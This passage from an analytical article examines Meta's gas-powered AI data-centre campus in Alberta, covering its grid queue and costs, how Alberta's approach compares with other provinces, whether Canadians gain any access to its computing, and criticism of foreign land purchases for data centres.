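Cost is another limit. At the C$77 billion per gigawatt that Peters & Co. estimated for two Alberta projects, building all 26.8 GW in the queue would cost about C$2.1 trillion (US$1.5 trillion). That is more than analysts expect the technology industry to spend on infrastructure worldwide in 2027. Alberta might attract a few more gigawatts over several years, but building the rest of the queue would require a large share of the world's chips and gas turbines.

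The AESO still has to study the requests in the queue, and speculative projects can delay serious ones. Even a few more completed projects would add a lot of demand to a grid this small. Three campuses the size of Meta's would need power equal to almost a quarter of Alberta's record demand.

### What followed Meta's announcement

Meta's choice gave other developers a strong example to show potential tenants. The queue grew by more than 7,000 MW between the end of July and October, but Meta's announcement may not be the main cause. The rules for developers that bring their own power had taken effect only in June, and these developers had good reason to apply early.

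Firm commitments have come more slowly. Capital Power still had not named a customer for Genesee in early December. At Keephills, the next step after the November update was another meeting with residents.

Canadian pension money has become more important to both projects. CPP Investments, a partner in the Keephills plan, is also co-leading the proposed takeover of Capital Power. If shareholders approve it, the fund will have an interest in the two power companies that seem best placed to supply Alberta's next large campus.

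Hunter praised the province for moving deliberately. He argued that in some parts of the United States, development went too fast, bills rose, and governments then imposed moratoriums. TransAlta benefits from a system that gave it scarce grid capacity, but Calgary's debate over a pause shows that the risk he describes is real.

### Alberta and the other provinces

Alberta's approach differs from those of provinces where a public utility supplies most of the power. Since 2023, the Quebec government has decided which new projects of 5 MW or more may connect to Hydro-Québec. British Columbia announced in October 2025 that it would hold a competition every two years, offering 300 MW to AI projects and 100 MW to other data centers. The combined 400 MW is less than half of what Meta received from the AESO.

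Those provinces offer cleaner hydro power and can choose projects for their economic value or usefulness to local companies. In its first phase, the AESO assessed whether a project was ready and whether the grid could support it, but its main criteria did not include who would use the computers.

Alberta's system is better for a company that wants a gigawatt quickly. Meta did not have to persuade a government that its campus was the best use of public hydro power. The tradeoff is that the campus depends on gas, and other Albertans will probably pay higher electricity bills until Greenlight opens.

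### A campus in Canada and computing for Canadians

Meta will own the chips in Sturgeon County and decide how to use them, so having the data center in Canada does not give Canadians access to it. A university in Edmonton that needed 1,000 chips for a month would have no more right to them than to chips in Louisiana. The university could buy computing power if Meta starts selling it through its planned cloud service, but Meta would set the price and could give its own products priority.

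When computing is reserved for Canadian users, a government or a Canadian company owns the machines, or a contract sets aside part of their capacity for domestic researchers, businesses or public services. Bell and Telus sell this kind of access. In May 2025, Bell announced plans for up to 500 MW in British Columbia, half the capacity of Meta's 1 GW campus.

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows American authorities to require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Canadian health records stored on an American company's servers in Alberta would therefore still be within reach of US law.

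The federal government set aside C$2 billion for domestic computing in its 2024 budget. At C$77 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 26 MW of computing and its share of a power plant. That is a useful amount for researchers, but Meta's campus will be almost 40 times as large.

A data center with Canadian investors may still provide no computing to Canadians. Keephills is backed by two Canadian investors and a Canadian power company, but its eventual customer could be American and keep all the computing for itself.

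### Who welcomes the deal, and who doubts its value

Premier Danielle Smith says artificial intelligence is changing the global economy and that Alberta is "making sure we lead rather than follow". To support the case for data centers, the Government of Alberta cites work AI already does for the province, such as predicting where wildfires are likely to start the next day. The wildfire model, built with an Edmonton company, is about 80% accurate. The government also cites Richard Sutton, the University of Alberta researcher who won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

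These are good examples of Canadian AI but weak arguments for Meta's campus. The wildfire model already works without the campus, and Sutton's colleagues will get no special access to it. The province also cites a 2017 PwC estimate that AI could add US$15.7 trillion to the global economy by 2030, but that figure doesn't show how much Alberta would earn from hosting another company's chips. Construction work, property tax and a new use for Alberta's gas are better arguments for the campus.

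Patrick Lennox, who worked in criminal intelligence with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, doubts that this is enough. In *AI Data Centres Invade Alberta* (2026), he objects to giving land to American technology companies in exchange for "a few general labour jobs in facilities management". His description undersells the permanent jobs, many of which are skilled, though 300 is a small number for so large a site.

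Rules from 1979 generally limit foreign buyers to two parcels of controlled land totaling no more than 20 acres, but the cabinet can grant exemptions. Lennox reports that in October 2025 it exempted two firms, Beacon Data Centers and Vibro Information Services, which together acquired more than 4,000 acres in five counties. By his count, foreign companies now control over 10,000 acres of Alberta for data centers.

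Lennox calculates that Vibro has 1,842.52 acres northeast of Edmonton. Vibro's registered address is a law firm's Calgary office, and its only listed director is a partner at that firm. The acreage and date are close to those of Meta's land purchase in Sturgeon County, so Vibro may have been buying for Meta, but Lennox does not make that connection, and the public records he describes do not confirm it or rule it out.

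The minister responsible, Dale Nally, called the exemptions routine. He said the rules exist because of concern about hostile states. The cabinet reviews every foreign purchase over 20 acres, he said, and typically approves those it considers healthy investments that will bring jobs.

The total area is less than 0.01% of the province, so Lennox's warning about the loss of land is overstated. His complaint about secrecy is much stronger. If the cabinet can exempt a company whose owners the public cannot identify, residents cannot judge whether the purchase is a healthy investment. Lennox also wants Ottawa to watch American purchases more closely during the trade war. The Investment Canada Act lets the federal government block or unwind investments that threaten national security.

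Alberta could have asked for some computing in return for grid power. Reserving 5% of Meta's allocation would have given Canadian researchers and companies nearly 50 MW, more than the federal C$2 billion could buy. Meta might have refused or asked for something in exchange, and running outside users' work on a campus designed for Meta's own would have been inconvenient. But the province was in a strong position in 2025, when developers were competing for 1,200 MW, and it could attach such a condition to future projects.
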